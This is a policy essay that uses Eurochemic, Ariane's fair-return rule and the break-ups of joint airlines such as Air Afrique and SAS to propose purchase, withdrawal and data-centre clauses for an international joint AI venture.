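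Eurochemic's lessons apparently weren't enough for Germany, though some German engineers surely benefited from them. The Commission thought KEWA still needed British and French know-how before it could build a large plant, and Germany never built one. Sweden, which had said it was joining to learn, never opened its Studsvik plant either. Britain and France later planned large plants partly for foreign fuel, especially from Japan and Germany, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Endless Trouble*. Even Belgium signed contracts to send fuel to La Hague. The rivals that won had mostly started before Eurochemic or outside it, and unlike Eurochemic, they had governments willing to pay for a large plant and keep it supplied with fuel.

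### Why AI could be worse

Suppose France joins a joint AI lab and sends it engineers from Mistral. After two years, they return to Mistral knowing which training methods work and which expensive experiments to skip. French ministries then buy Mistral's models because the jobs and taxes stay in France. Without France breaking any rule, the joint lab has paid to improve a competitor and lost a customer.

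Germany took over a decade to get from the Eurochemic convention to a small pilot plant, whereas an AI engineer with enough chips could try out a new training method within weeks. AI knowledge also goes out of date faster, which limits the damage, but a member that keeps sending people to the project will keep learning new methods.

An AI venture's costs could behave much as Eurochemic's did at Mol. Suppose that fixed costs, such as data centres, staff and the last training run, make up 80 per cent of a hypothetical venture's total at full use. If customers use 90 per cent of its capacity, each request costs 9 per cent more than at full use. If members turn to their national champions and use drops to 40 per cent, each request costs 2.2 times as much, which gives other customers a reason to leave as well.

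### Clauses that might hold members

The founders could ban rival projects. MacAskill's proposed limit on training runs outside his project would do this while leaving small models unrestricted. But a country with a successful lab may refuse to sign, and the countries that did sign would have nothing to fall back on if the venture failed. Sweden's worry about a blockade applies equally to AI.

European competition law is another obstacle. The Commission found that United Reprocessors restricted competition by coordinating investment, fixing prices and sharing out work. It allowed the agreement only because it expected the market to be too small at first for several large plants. The permission was to lapse once the three plants had averaged 75 per cent of capacity for two years, or at the end of 1986 at the latest. Until then, the Commission demanded details of prices and contracts. An AI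 venture could ask for a similar temporary permission, but it would have trouble showing that the market is too small. It might instead have to rely on a safety argument or on a treaty that overrides the competition rules.

A minimum purchase requirement would have helped Eurochemic most. In an AI venture, each member would promise to pay for a set amount of computing time every year, whether or not it used the time. Governments couldn't easily force private firms to buy from the venture, but they could commit their own ministries, hospitals and universities to buying, and give away any time they didn't need.

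One objection is that guaranteed customers would give the venture less reason to improve. This is more serious for AI than for reprocessing, because recovered uranium is much the same wherever it comes from, whereas a model that is a year behind may be nearly useless for some work. Members could promise to buy from the venture for only two years at a time, and suspend the promise if its models fell too far behind on tests chosen by outsiders. The venture would then try to do well on those tests, possibly at the expense of everything else, but that is still better than making hospitals use a bad model for a decade.

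The founders could also release knowledge in stages. Eurochemic gave its shareholders access to results from the start and asked for no fuel in return. An AI venture could give every member safety findings immediately but withhold its training methods for a period such as eighteen months, with earlier access for members that had kept their purchase commitments. Small countries might complain that they had joined mainly to learn and were getting outdated information. The delay would also be hard to enforce, because engineers remember the methods they use. Eurochemic's staff and trainees needed permission to pass on what they had learned about its work, but such a rule can't make people forget what they know. Longer contracts and better pay would probably keep more knowledge inside the venture than secrecy rules would.

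A rule on conflicts of interest would be simpler than any of these. A government that owned or subsidised a rival lab would have no vote on the venture's expansion, prices or product range, though it could keep its vote on safety. Eurochemic did the opposite by giving every government a veto over new plants. The objection is that governments with rival labs are also likely to be the largest investors, and they won't put in billions without a say in how the venture spends the money. If most members had rival labs, few might be left to vote. A compromise would be to let these governments vote on commercial decisions but not veto them.

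Tan and colleagues' Public AI Company would avoid some of these conflicts by linking the national labs instead of competing with them. But it would then have to divide the work among the labs, much as United Reprocessors did, and a lab that expected a fixed share would have less reason to improve.

Minimum-purchase requirements seem the most useful of these clauses, because they show before construction starts whether members want the product or only the training. If governments won't commit even their own ministries to buying, the founders should probably drop the business and fund a research lab, which would cost less and could still spread knowledge. The European Future AI Lab is closer to this model because it is a non-profit, and its members can buy from anyone without putting it out of business.

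## Sharing out contracts while a private rival cuts prices

Eurochemic's members competed with their own company. The governments behind the Ariane rocket avoided that by building one rocket together and having each country's factories make part of it. Arianespace, the company that sells the launches, led the commercial market for more than two decades. Then SpaceX, a private American company, began selling launches for about a third of the price.

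### A company between the agency and the factories

European governments wanted their own rocket because they couldn't rely on American ones. In 1974 NASA would launch French and German communications satellites only if they weren't used commercially, according to *La politique des lanceurs spatiaux* (2019), a report by France's public auditor, the Cour des comptes. The European Space Agency (ESA), an intergovernmental organisation created in 1975, took charge of developing the European rocket, Ariane.

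ESA also ordered the first six production rockets, in 1978. The negotiations over that order persuaded several governments that ESA's decision-making and funding procedures were too rigid for a business. But the Conseil fédéral suisse's *Message concernant la phase de production des lanceurs européens ARIANE* (1981) explained to the Swiss parliament that Switzerland had thought ESA could solve these problems, and that France had agreed until West Germany pressed for industry to take over. France then proposed a French company, owned by the manufacturers and by CNES, the French space agency.

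According to a founder's account in Via Satellite (2026), 36 manufacturers, 11 banks and CNES agreed to invest in Arianespace if the first launch succeeded, which it did on 24 December 1979. The founders hurried to register the company in March 1980, before a launch could fail, and the next one failed in May. French shareholders held 59 per cent of the company, including 34 per cent held by CNES, and German shareholders held about 20 per cent.

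A declaration between governments connects Arianespace to ESA. In *Commitments of the Participants*, of which Japan's space agency, JAXA, keeps a copy, the governments agreed to prefer Ariane for their own satellites unless it was unreasonably worse on cost, reliability or suitability. They also lent Arianespace ESA's tools, facilities and know-how free of charge. Development had cost about 2.2 billion Swiss francs, none of which Arianespace had to recover from customers. The Swiss government defended this by saying that the United States did the same for the Space Shuttle.

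The declaration also made it easier to sell launches to outsiders. Under a 1973 agreement, two-thirds of the participating states had to approve the conditions for these launches. From 1980, a sale went ahead unless two-thirds voted to prohibit it as a breach of the commitment to peaceful use, and they had at most ten weeks to do so. Switzerland objected to this change and lost. An AI venture could use a similar rule for ordinary sales of access.

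Calling the document a "declaration" saved time, because only Switzerland and the Netherlands regarded it as a treaty that needed parliamentary approval. According to JAXA's *Declaration by Certain European Governments Relating to the Ariane Launcher Production Phase* (1980), eight countries had joined by October 1981, but Switzerland, the Netherlands and Ireland had not.

### How fair return works

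Under ESA's rule of fair return, each member's industry receives contracts roughly in proportion to what the member pays. ESA measures this with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = country's share of contracts ÷ country's share of contributions

The ideal coefficient is 1, which means a state's share of the contracts matches its share of the funding. Suppose a programme costs €1 billion, ESA spends €100 million on management, and €900 million goes to industry. A state that pays 20 per cent, or €200 million, expects about €180 million in contracts. If its firms win only €150 million, they have 16.7 per cent of the work, so the coefficient is 0.83 and the state is owed another €30 million in contracts.

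Suppose the programme needs a fuel tank. A foreign company would make it for €30 million, and the best firm in the country that is short of contracts wants €36 million. Fair return gives ESA a reason to pay the extra €6 million. ESA also weights contracts by their technological interest, so a large order for concrete may not make up a country's shortfall.

Switzerland paid 1.2 per cent of the first Ariane's development costs, and Swiss firms won work that included the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellites during launch. When production began, Arianespace had to keep this division of work as far as possible. A later version of this rule, in Tractatenblad's *Declaration by certain European governments on the Ariane launcher production phase* (1991), let Arianespace seek other bids only if a supplier's offer was unreasonable on price, quality or delivery. It first had to give its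 reasons to the supplier's government and to ESA. The existing supplier could then keep the job by matching the best bid.

That last right discourages competition, because a newcomer has to spend money on a bid that mainly helps the existing supplier set its price. Moving the work is difficult anyway, because a new factory needs tools, trained staff and proof that its parts are safe to fly, and the country that paid for the old factory loses jobs.

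More than 600 companies in 13 countries work on the current rocket, Ariane 6, according to ArianeGroup (2022), its main manufacturer. The main stage comes from near Paris, the upper stage from Bremen, the booster casings from near Rome and the fairing from Switzerland. These parts come together across the Atlantic, at the launch site in French Guiana.

### What Intelsat did instead

Intelsat bought its satellites by open international tender. The treaty clause, reproduced as JAXA's *Article XIII*, required each contract to go to the bidder with the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If two bids were equally good, the contract went to the one that would do more to stimulate worldwide competition.

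The interim agreement of 1964 included a weak form of fair return. Intelsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price and, subject to that, try to distribute contracts roughly in proportion to members' shares. At the conference on permanent terms, Britain wanted to keep both principles, according to *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969). The permanent clause left out the principle of distributing contracts by share.

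American firms won most of the big satellite contracts under these rules. Other members could accept this because they had joined for telephone circuits, and a cheaper satellite meant cheaper circuits for everyone. By contrast, many governments joined the Ariane programme largely to get work for their own factories. They could have bought launches without paying to develop a rocket, though not on terms they controlled.

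Intelsat's rule even helped Ariane. By 1981 Intelsat had bought three Ariane launches and planned to divide future orders between European and American rockets to encourage competition. The European governments had promised one another to support Ariane in organisations such as Intelsat.

### From market leader to distant second

Ariane had over half of the commercial launch market for much of the 1990s and again in 2007. Between 2009 and 2018, Ariane 5 launched almost half of the commercial geostationary satellites open to competition, according to the French Senate report *Rapport d'information sur la politique des lanceurs spatiaux* (Primas and Bockel, 2019). The rocket could carry two large satellites at once, and 100 of its 105 flights were complete successes.

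It was also lucky that its rivals were weak. American rockets mostly served the US government, Japanese rockets were too expensive, and American export rules kept most satellites off Chinese rockets. Of the two main sellers of Russian and Ukrainian rockets, one went bankrupt in 2009 and the other had repeated quality problems.

| Year | Ariane 5 and 6 launches | SpaceX Falcon launches |
|---|---|---|
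| 2013 | 4 | 3 |
| 2014 | 6 | 6 |
| 2015 | 6 | 7 |
| 2016 | 7 | 9 |
| 2017 | 6 | 18 |
| 2018 | 6 | 21 |
| 2019 | 4 | 13 |
| 2020 | 3 | 26 |
| 2021 | 3 | 31 |
| 2022 | 3 | 61 |
| 2023 | 2 | 96 |
| 2024 | 1 | 134 |
| 2025 | 4 | 165 |

The Falcon figures up to 2018 come from Primas and Bockel. The nine for 2016 presumably include a rocket that exploded on the ground. The later figures overstate SpaceX's lead among paying customers, because most of its recent launches have carried satellites for its own internet service, Starlink.

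In 1980 the governments priced a full Ariane launch at 175 million francs and a place on a shared launch at 95 million. By the late 2010s an Ariane 5 launch cost about $150 million and a Falcon 9 launch $50–60 million. Two customers sharing an Ariane 5 would pay around $75 million each, closer to the Falcon 9 price, but one might have to wait for the other's satellite. SpaceX raised its advertised Falcon 9 price only slightly, from about $62 million in 2018 to about $70 million in 2024.

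The French auditor says SpaceX took the lead in 2017. The change was less sudden than that suggests, because Arianespace still won five of the seven geostationary launch contracts open to competition in 2018. But that market had shrunk from 24 contracts in 2015.

### Ariane 6 and the return of subsidies

ESA's members approved Ariane 6 in December 2014, largely in response to SpaceX, and committed €4 billion. They also gave industry more control. Airbus and the engine maker Safran combined their rocket businesses, first as a joint venture with 450 staff, according to EuropaWire's *New Company With Initial Workforce of 450* (2014). The venture became ArianeGroup and bought CNES's shares in Arianespace, raising its stake to about 74 per cent. The rocket's designer, main manufacturer and seller then had the same owner, which removed one source of conflict.

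In return, industry was supposed to take the commercial risk. ESA had paid subsidies to cover Arianespace's operating losses, and CNES had put in new capital in 2004 and 2010. Under the 2014 deal, the operating subsidies would end and governments would guarantee a minimum number of launches.

The bargain didn't last. Ariane 6 was due to fly in 2020 but first flew on 9 July 2024 (ESA, *Liftoff as Ariane 6 takes flight for the first time*, 2026). In November 2023, ESA's members agreed to support it with up to €340 million a year from its sixteenth flight, in exchange for an 11 per cent cut in industry's costs. The full amount would be €57 million per launch at six flights a year, or €38 million at nine, which is still more than half the advertised price of a Falcon 9.

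Ariane 6 will probably fly six times in 2026. A fault in a turbopump, which feeds fuel to an engine, limited the year's launches, according to *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence* (SatNews, 2026). Flights resumed on 24 November with 36 satellites for Amazon's internet service, and the next launch is due on 17 December, according to *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December* (Parsonson, 2026). Amazon's service competes with SpaceX's Starlink, so Amazon has a good reason to buy launches from other companies, although it has also used SpaceX's Falcon. ArianeGroup's managers dislike hearing their company called a dinosaur and say more orders are coming. *ArianeGroup irritée par l'image de "dinosaure" que certains lui collent* (Boero, 2026) puts these at up to ten launches.

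ESA is also trying competition among European firms. In 2025 it shortlisted five private companies for its European Launcher Challenge, and that November member states pledged about €900 million. The companies compete to sell launches instead of sharing the work on a rocket that ESA designs. But governments mostly fund firms from their own countries, so fair return still influences who gets the money.

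### Why Arianespace lost its lead

Fair return certainly raised costs. SpaceX builds nearly everything on one site and uses one type of engine, whereas Ariane uses three types and is built in factories across Europe. In their Senate report, Primas and Bockel quote France's aerospace research office, which called the rule uneconomic when a few countries take part and a real handicap at the scale of Europe. The French defence minister said the rule added layers of contract management and duplicated skills.

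Yet Arianespace operated under fair return throughout the years it led the market, so the rule alone can't have made it fail. But the rule left Ariane with high costs, which became dangerous once a cheaper competitor appeared, and made it harder to respond. ESA's requirements for Ariane 6 would have let ArianeGroup seek new bids from its subcontractors if a country's firms had earned back what the country had invested and refused to cut prices. The participating states never formally approved this clause, and by 2019 they were strongly contesting it.

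Reusable rockets came slightly too late to explain the loss of the lead, though they are a popular explanation. SpaceX first reflew a booster in March 2017, and only five of its 18 launches that year used a reflown booster. Falcon 9 was already cheap when SpaceX threw it away after each flight. Reuse does explain much of what happened next, since no company could easily build 165 new rockets a year.

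Europe's governments and manufacturers didn't believe in reusable rockets in 2014 and chose technology they knew. They also had less to gain from reuse. Alain Charmeau, then head of ArianeGroup, pointed out in 2018 that with ten launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his factories would build one rocket and then have nothing to do. Fair return makes this worse, because those factories are what many members paid for. De Selding's *French Defense Ministry* reports that the ministry also thought the auditor had overestimated how well SpaceX's model would work in Europe.

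US government demand probably helped SpaceX more than reusable rockets did at the start. NASA gave SpaceX a contract for 12 supply flights in 2008, two years before Falcon 9 first flew. The French auditor says US agencies paid far above market prices, which let SpaceX charge commercial customers less. The United States launched 20 to 31 rockets a year in the late 2010s, compared with about ten in Europe, and had two main public buyers. Europe's demand was split among ESA, the European Union, a weather satellite agency and several governments, some of which bought foreign rockets. However, United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, also sold to the US government for years and never captured the commercial market. Public orders helped SpaceX undercut Ariane, but it also needed a cheap rocket.

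Europe's wish for its own access to space explains why Ariane survived, and perhaps why it changed so slowly. If governments will pay almost any price for a rocket, it can survive losing customers. GRIP (2026), a Belgian peace research group, argues that Ariane 6's backers combined the case for independence with the case for competitiveness mainly to win the support of member states, and that the two aren't really compatible. The delay to Ariane 6 supports this. Ariane 5 retired in July 2023, a year before its successor flew, so European institutions that had paid for independence had to buy Falcon launches from SpaceX for a space telescope and for navigation satellites.

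ESA still wants to launch its own astronauts and has proposed a €9 billion programme to do so by 2036, according to *European Crew Launch Capability Could Require Second Ariane 6 Launch Pad* (Parsonson, 2026).

Arianespace seems to have lost its lead because its rival had a simpler rocket and generous American orders, and reuse then made that lead very hard to regain. Fair return ranks third among the causes, mainly because it kept Europe from reorganising its factories when it needed to.

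### Would members have paid without it?

Defenders of fair return say Europe would have had no rocket without it. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a paper from the industry's trade association, describes the rule as the guarantee of public funding, with no apparent replacement. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, called it "a very fundamental rule" for member states, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy*. Eurospace's members depend on this money and Aschbacher has to raise it, so neither is neutral, but the funding record supports them. ESA's rocket programmes are optional, and even with fair return France paid half of the original €4 billion for Ariane 6, 58 per cent of a top-up in 2016 and 69 per cent of another in 2018. Other countries are unlikely to have paid more if they had received less work.

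Fair return can save money even for the country that pays most. France paid about 64 per cent of the first Ariane's development. If developing the rocket alone would have cost France 100, and sharing the work raised the total to 120, France would still have paid only 77. Sharing would have had to raise the total by more than 57 per cent before France was better off alone.

Dividing the work this way works for development, which governments pay for once. In production it adds to the cost of every rocket, and the customer can go elsewhere. The mistake in how Ariane was organized was therefore to extend the division of work to production and protect it for decades.

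ESA has begun to loosen the rule, starting with launch contracts. *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* (Advanced Television, 2024) describes an approach in which the winner of a contract chooses how to spend the money. A venture could go further and set each country's contribution after the competition, based on what that country's firms won. Governments would then have no reason to complain about a poor return, but the venture wouldn't know its budget until it had chosen its suppliers.

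### Which AI work can be shared out

A joint AI venture would start in a worse position than Arianespace, which had decades of weak competition before SpaceX. The private labs are already ahead, and they replace their models every few months. A venture that spent a year dividing contracts among its members' firms could miss a generation of models.

Some of the work would spread well anyway.

| Work | Effect of spreading it among members |
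|---|---|
| Power stations and grid connections | Good, since cheap electricity is in different places |
| Data centres that answer customers' requests | Good, since each can run its own copy of the model |
| Testing and evaluation | Good, since independent teams find different faults |
| Adapting models to local languages and laws | Good, since local firms know more |
| One large training run | Poor, since the chips have to exchange data constantly |
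| Designing the model and its training software | Poor, since small decisions affect each other every day |
| Making advanced chips | Impossible, since very few factories can do it |

Evaluation is the best work to share out among members. Several countries can test the same model without slowing each other down, and a second opinion is worth paying extra for if necessary. Testing would also give members knowledge they need to vote sensibly on safety. Sites that hold the weights are harder to share out because of security.

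Strict fair return wouldn't work for the whole budget. Suppose the United States pays 52 per cent, as in MacAskill's plan, and the other members pay 48. If 60 per cent of the money goes on chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan, which isn't a member, 40 per cent is left. Even if the other members received every remaining contract, including the research, their coefficient would be 0.83. They would still get less work than they paid for, and the venture would have moved its research team for political reasons.

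Data centres could become as hard to move as the rocket factories, though they look like an easy way to compensate members. Chips need replacing every few years, and a host country will want the next batch to protect local jobs, even if another country now has cheaper power. The founders should award sites for one generation of chips at a time and give the old host no right to match a better offer. They should put these terms in the treaty, since the Ariane 6 clause on new bids failed because the states had not formally approved it.

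The core of the project would do better to follow Intelsat's rule of buying on quality, price and delivery, and repaying members with the product. A country that pays 10 per cent could receive 10 per cent of the computing capacity for its own hospitals, companies and universities. Politicians may find this less appealing than a new factory. But a government that would join only for the construction contracts probably doesn't want the AI very much, and its money would come with demands that make the models worse.

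Founders who want independence more than a competitive product can reasonably accept higher costs. They should budget for a permanent subsidy from the start, rather than promise to end it and then restore it before the first model is ready.

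## Providing for withdrawal and break-up

Joint airlines are the best evidence on how a treaty-chartered company ends, because most governments that shared an airline broke up. The governments behind Ariane, by contrast, have stayed together through fifty years of arguments about money.

### Air Afrique

In 1961 eleven newly independent French-speaking states signed the treaty of Yaoundé and founded Air Afrique, because few of them could afford an airline alone. Each state held 6 per cent of the company, for a total of 66 per cent. Two French airlines held the rest and leased the company its first planes.

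The members soon quarrelled over jobs and offices. Cameroon's president complained that too few Cameroonians had senior posts and that the head office was in Abidjan, in Ivory Coast, when Douala in Cameroon was the busiest African city on the network. Cameroon founded its own airline in July 1971 and withdrew from Air Afrique in September. That year the company moved its Central African office from Douala to Libreville in Gabon, which angered Chad's president so much that he threatened to leave too. Gabon left anyway about five years later to start Air Gabon.

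The governments that stayed often didn't pay for the seats they reserved. By early 1985 the airline had debts of $250 million, about a fifth of which came from unpaid contributions. A French official, Rolland Billecart, took over in 1989, cut 1,600 jobs and bought four Airbuses. In 1994 the region's currency lost half its value, which doubled the local cost of foreign debts. Billecart blamed government interference for the airline's troubles, while his employees blamed the Airbuses. When his successor needed 20 billion CFA francs from the members, only Ivory Coast, Mali and Senegal paid their share.

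Creditors took back four Airbuses from Air Afrique in 1998. By 2001 the company had about 4,600 employees and six planes. Air France planned to close it and start a new airline under the same name, but Air Afrique went bankrupt in February 2002 with one leased aircraft left. The members had almost nothing to divide except debts. Air France took over most of the routes, and former employees spent years trying to collect their severance pay.

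### East African Airways

Britain's East African territories founded their airline in 1946 with £50,000. Kenya held 67.7 per cent, Uganda 22.6, Tanganyika 9 and Zanzibar 0.7. After independence, Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania ran it jointly, along with their railways, harbours and post. The three presidents were supposed to settle the largest questions together, but they stopped meeting after Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, because Tanzania's president refused to meet him.

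Tanzania and Uganda then fell behind on their payments to the airline. Uganda founded its own carrier in 1976. The joint airline stopped flying in January 1977 and went into liquidation in February with debts of $120 million, much of it owed to the Kenyan government. Kenya and Tanzania each started a national airline within months. Kenya had an advantage because the joint airline's head office and main base were in Nairobi. The four long-range jets went back to Britain.

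The three governments agreed on a division only in 1984, with help from a Swiss mediator, Victor Umbricht. They divided the net assets of all their joint services together, with 42 per cent going to Kenya, 32 to Tanzania and 26 to Uganda. Each country mostly kept the assets already on its soil, and Kenya and Tanzania owed Uganda compensation because it had less than its share. Each government also took on the pensions of its own citizens. Former employees in Tanzania were still in court over their pensions decades later.

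### Malaysia–Singapore Airlines

Singapore left Malaysia in 1965, but the two countries kept a joint airline. From 1966 each government held about 42.8 per cent, and the British and Australian airlines BOAC and Qantas were among the other shareholders. Malaysia wanted better flights between its own towns. Singapore, a single city, had no domestic routes and wanted to become an international hub.

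In January 1971 the governments of Malaysia and Singapore agreed to split Malaysia-Singapore Airlines (MSA), allowing more than a year and a half for the process. Meanwhile, the airline kept flying and expanded in Europe. When it closed at the end of September 1972, Singapore Airlines took all twelve Boeing jets, the headquarters building and most of the international network, which reached 22 cities in 18 countries. Malaysia's new airline took the smaller propeller planes for domestic flights. The partners fought over the valuable initials "MSA". Singapore had kept them by naming its company Mercury Singapore Airlines, but changed the name after Malaysia threatened to sue.

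This break-up was by far the cleanest, because the company was solvent and had only two main owners, who wanted different planes. The members of an AI venture would probably all want the newest model. A model is in one respect easier to divide than a fleet, since each side can have a complete copy. But if the model is dangerous, the main concern is to prevent those copies.

### Gulf Air

Gulf Air broke up as its members left one at a time. From 1974, Bahrain, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman each owned a quarter. The airline was based in Bahrain, and the other owners increasingly wanted their own hubs.

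| Member | Its own airline | Left Gulf Air |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Qatar Airways, flying from 1994 | 2002 |
| Abu Dhabi | Etihad, founded 2003 | 2005 |
| Oman | Oman Air, flying from 1993 | 2007 |

Qatar and Oman owned part of Gulf Air for years while building up competing airlines. The company survived when owners left, so its fleet stayed together, but each departure left fewer governments to cover its losses. In 2007 it was losing about $1 million a day, or about $365 million a year. Four equal owners would have paid about $90 million each, but Bahrain was the only owner left and faced the whole amount.

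### SAS under fixed shares

Scandinavia's joint airline also began with quarrels. In 1946 Sweden wanted at least half of the new company, and Denmark and Norway threatened to go ahead without it. They settled on three-sevenths for Sweden and two-sevenths each for Denmark and Norway. In 1950 the Norwegian airline threatened to leave, and the three airlines responded by merging their operations completely.

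The SAS terms appear in a bill that the Swedish government sent to parliament (Kungl. Maj:t, 1950). The three national airlines handed over their aircraft and spare parts, with cash payments to bring their contributions into the ratio 3:2:2. They kept their land and buildings and leased SAS what it needed. They shared profits and losses in the same ratio, but a creditor could pursue any of them for the full amount it was owed. Each airline had up to six votes on the board, where most decisions needed a simple majority, so the Swedish airline had only a third of the votes despite holding three-sevenths of the capital.

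The SAS agreement ran for 25 years and sent disputes to arbitration. If one or two members left, the others could continue under the SAS name. A government could also, through its national airline, require SAS to fly unprofitable domestic routes on negotiated terms. A similar clause might have let Malaysia pay for the domestic flights it wanted instead of arguing about the airline's whole strategy.

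The governments limited their support in advance, guaranteeing losses only up to about 35 million Danish kroner, spread equally over five years. SAS was to use half of any later surplus to repay them. Until the governments were repaid, the national airlines needed official permission to pay dividends, which could not exceed 5 per cent of the share capital. The airlines' negotiators thought the guarantee was too small because it covered only about 3.5 per cent of expected turnover. They also wanted the state and private investors to have equal stakes in each national airline. Officials from the three countries agreed, arguing that this would make the consortium stronger and more efficient.

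The 3:2:2 ratio of Swedish, Danish and Norwegian ownership in SAS lasted more than half a century. In 2001 the three national companies became one listed company, in which Sweden held 21.4 per cent and Denmark and Norway 14.3 per cent each. Norway sold its last shares in 2018. Sweden announced in 2022 that it would invest no more money, and SAS sought protection from its creditors a few weeks later. SAS has since completed its restructuring in the US and Swedish courts, according to ch-aviation's *SAS exits US Chapter 11, Swedish reorganisation*. The old shares became worthless, which ended Swedish state ownership.

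Air France-KLM bought a minority stake in SAS in August 2024 (Air France-KLM, 2024). By mid-2025 the American investment firm Castlelake held 32 per cent, the Danish state 26.4, Air France-KLM 19.9, the Danish investor Lind Invest 8.6 and others 13.1 (Air France-KLM, 2025). Air France-KLM planned to buy out Castlelake and Lind in the second half of 2026, raising its stake to 60.5 per cent, while Denmark kept its shares and board seats. The deal is late, and competition authorities still had to approve it in December, according to B.T.'s *SAS' kommende ejer planlægger et navneskift* (2026). Comiteau's *Air France-KLM to rebrand as Aravel Group* (2026) reports that SAS should now join the group in 2027.

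So two of SAS's three governments have also left. But Norway could leave by selling shares on a stock exchange, without any need to divide up the planes.

### What separated SAS from the others

| | Air Afrique | East African | Malaysia–Singapore | Gulf Air | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members wanted different things | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A member started a rival before leaving | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
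| Members didn't pay what they owed | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Not a main cause | Apparently not |
| Nationality affected jobs | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Main assets could cross borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SAS lasted even though its members had different national aims and its aircraft were as easy to move as those in Nairobi, so neither factor explains its survival. Politics in hiring doesn't explain it either. The SAS agreement called for a reasonable balance of Swedes, Danes and Norwegians among the staff, though within an efficient organisation, and private owners had a reason to insist on efficiency.

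The cases differ more clearly in whether there were rivals and unpaid bills. The Scandinavian airlines had given SAS their planes, so none of them could easily go back to flying alone. Norway had a competitor, Braathens, but it was private, and SAS eventually absorbed it. Malaysia and Singapore had neither rivals nor unpaid bills and still separated, but they did so on schedule and with working airlines. Different aims seem to make members want to leave, while unpaid bills and rivals determine how much damage their departure does.

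Five airlines are too few to prove this. Denmark, Norway and Sweden were also rich, friendly and stable, and Tanzania's president would have refused to meet Idi Amin under any agreement. Still, founders can choose the rules on payment and withdrawal, unlike their members' future politics.

### Notice, and the right to carry on

An AI venture should end a departing member's financial obligations later than its access. Two years' notice seems about right for the financial obligations, since Malaysia and Singapore needed nearly that long and data centres take time to replace. The member should lose access to the model weights and training code the day it announces its departure, or it will have two years to copy them. It should also lose its vote on new investments. Its duty to protect secrets should continue after it leaves, as under the Treaty of Almelo.

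If the founders have split the decryption key among themselves, they have to replace it whenever a member leaves. Otherwise former members still hold valid pieces of the key, and enough of them together could decrypt an old copy of the weights. The remaining members should re-encrypt every stored copy with a new key and destroy the old copies.

The treaty should let the remaining members continue, as SAS's agreement did, and specify who can close the venture. Three members of the Arab Organization for Industrialization declared it finished while the fourth kept it running.

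These rules suit the departure of a small member. If the United States left MacAskill's proposed project, it would take more than half the capital and half the computing power. The founders should include a clause that treats its departure as a break-up and gives the remaining members a full copy of the latest model, under the existing security and safety rules. This would create another copy that could be stolen, but it would make the United States less tempted to leave as soon as the project had built AGI and keep the benefits for itself.

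### The buy-out price

Gulf Air's members could leave while the company was losing money, and the last one was left to pay for everything. A member that leaves should therefore owe its share of all debts and commitments from before it gave notice, as at Intelsat. Air Afrique let arrears build up for years. Members in arrears should instead lose votes and computing time long before anyone talks about leaving.

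If the venture succeeds, a departing member may demand a large sum just when the remaining members need cash for chips. The remaining members should be able to pay in instalments over about five years, and to stop paying if the departing member breaks its promises on secrecy.

The treaty should set a method of valuation, because any fixed price will soon be wrong. In Air France-KLM's planned purchase of SAS shares, the price depends on SAS's latest results when the deal closes, including its earnings and net debt. Earnings are a poor guide to the value of an AI developer that has just spent heavily on a model and sold little access to it, so an independent valuer would have to estimate what investors would pay. The founders should choose the valuer, or at least the body that appoints one, while they are still on good terms.

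### What a leaver may keep

Hospitals and ministries in a departing country will depend on the venture's models, so the venture could reasonably let them buy access for another two or three years at the price other customers pay. The country could also keep its citizens' data, the software its firms built on the venture's models, and any older models the venture has already released. It should not keep the weights of the newest models or the code for training them.

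Staff are harder to deal with. James Hogan ran Gulf Air until 2006 and then went straight to Etihad, the rival Abu Dhabi had founded. The venture could offer a departing member's engineers jobs and visas in another member country, and many might accept, especially if their pensions didn't depend on where they ended up.

### Data centres on a member's soil

SAS's division of property is a good starting point for an AI venture. The host country would own the land, the building and the power connection, and the venture would own the chips and lease the space. If the host withdrew, the venture would have six months to remove its chips or sell them to the host at the valuer's price.

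Chips can leave a host country only if its police and customs officers allow it, whereas aircraft can be flown out before a dispute becomes serious. Owning the chips would therefore give the venture little protection in a real dispute. Limiting how much computing power each country hosts would protect it more reliably. No member except the largest should host more than the venture can do without.

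That limit conflicts with the security case for having few sites. If half the computing power is in the United States and the rest is split equally among other countries, each of them hosts 25 per cent of the total if there are two, or about 17 per cent if there are three.

### A member with 20 per cent leaves

Suppose the venture has 100 units of computing power, half serving customers and half training the next model. Norland, an invented member with 10 per cent of the shares, hosts 20 of the units, and its own customers use 5. Norland's government then seizes the data centre, announces that it is leaving the venture, and turns out to have a working copy of the weights.

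The others have 80 units left and still serve customers who need 45, so they have 35 for training instead of 50. If the main training site isn't in Norland, a training run that would have taken 100 days now takes 143, which is an inconvenient but survivable delay.

Norland has 20 units and needs only 5 for its customers. The other 15 are free for research, which is 43 per cent of what the whole venture has left for training. Norland has become a serious competitor with a fifth of the chips because it took the model and left most of the customers behind.

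The financial settlement depends on how the company is valued. Suppose its assets, after debts, are worth $400 billion at cost, including $60 billion for the chips in Norland, and investors would have paid $1 trillion for it before the theft.

| | Valued at cost | Valued by investors |
|---|---|---|
| Norland's 10 per cent | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Chips it keeps | $60 billion | $60 billion |
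| Settlement | Norland pays $20 billion | Norland receives $40 billion |

Suppose the theft lowers the company's value by $300 billion, because customers can get the same model elsewhere. The other members bear 90 per cent of that, or $270 billion. If they refuse to pay Norland its $40 billion, they recover about 15 per cent of their loss. Financial penalties alone won't deter a government that thinks the model is worth having.

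Technical controls might do more. Expiring permits and sealed chips would hold Norland up for a while, unless it had other chips.

The other members could also refuse to sell Norland new chips. Suppose a quarter of the original chips wear out or become obsolete each year. After two years, Norland would have 10 units, with 5 left for research. If the others had rebuilt to 100 units by then, they would have 55 for training, and Norland's research capacity would have fallen from 43 to 9 per cent of theirs. This works only if the members control the supply of chips and nobody outside breaks the embargo. Two years is also a long time if the stolen model can speed up AI research.

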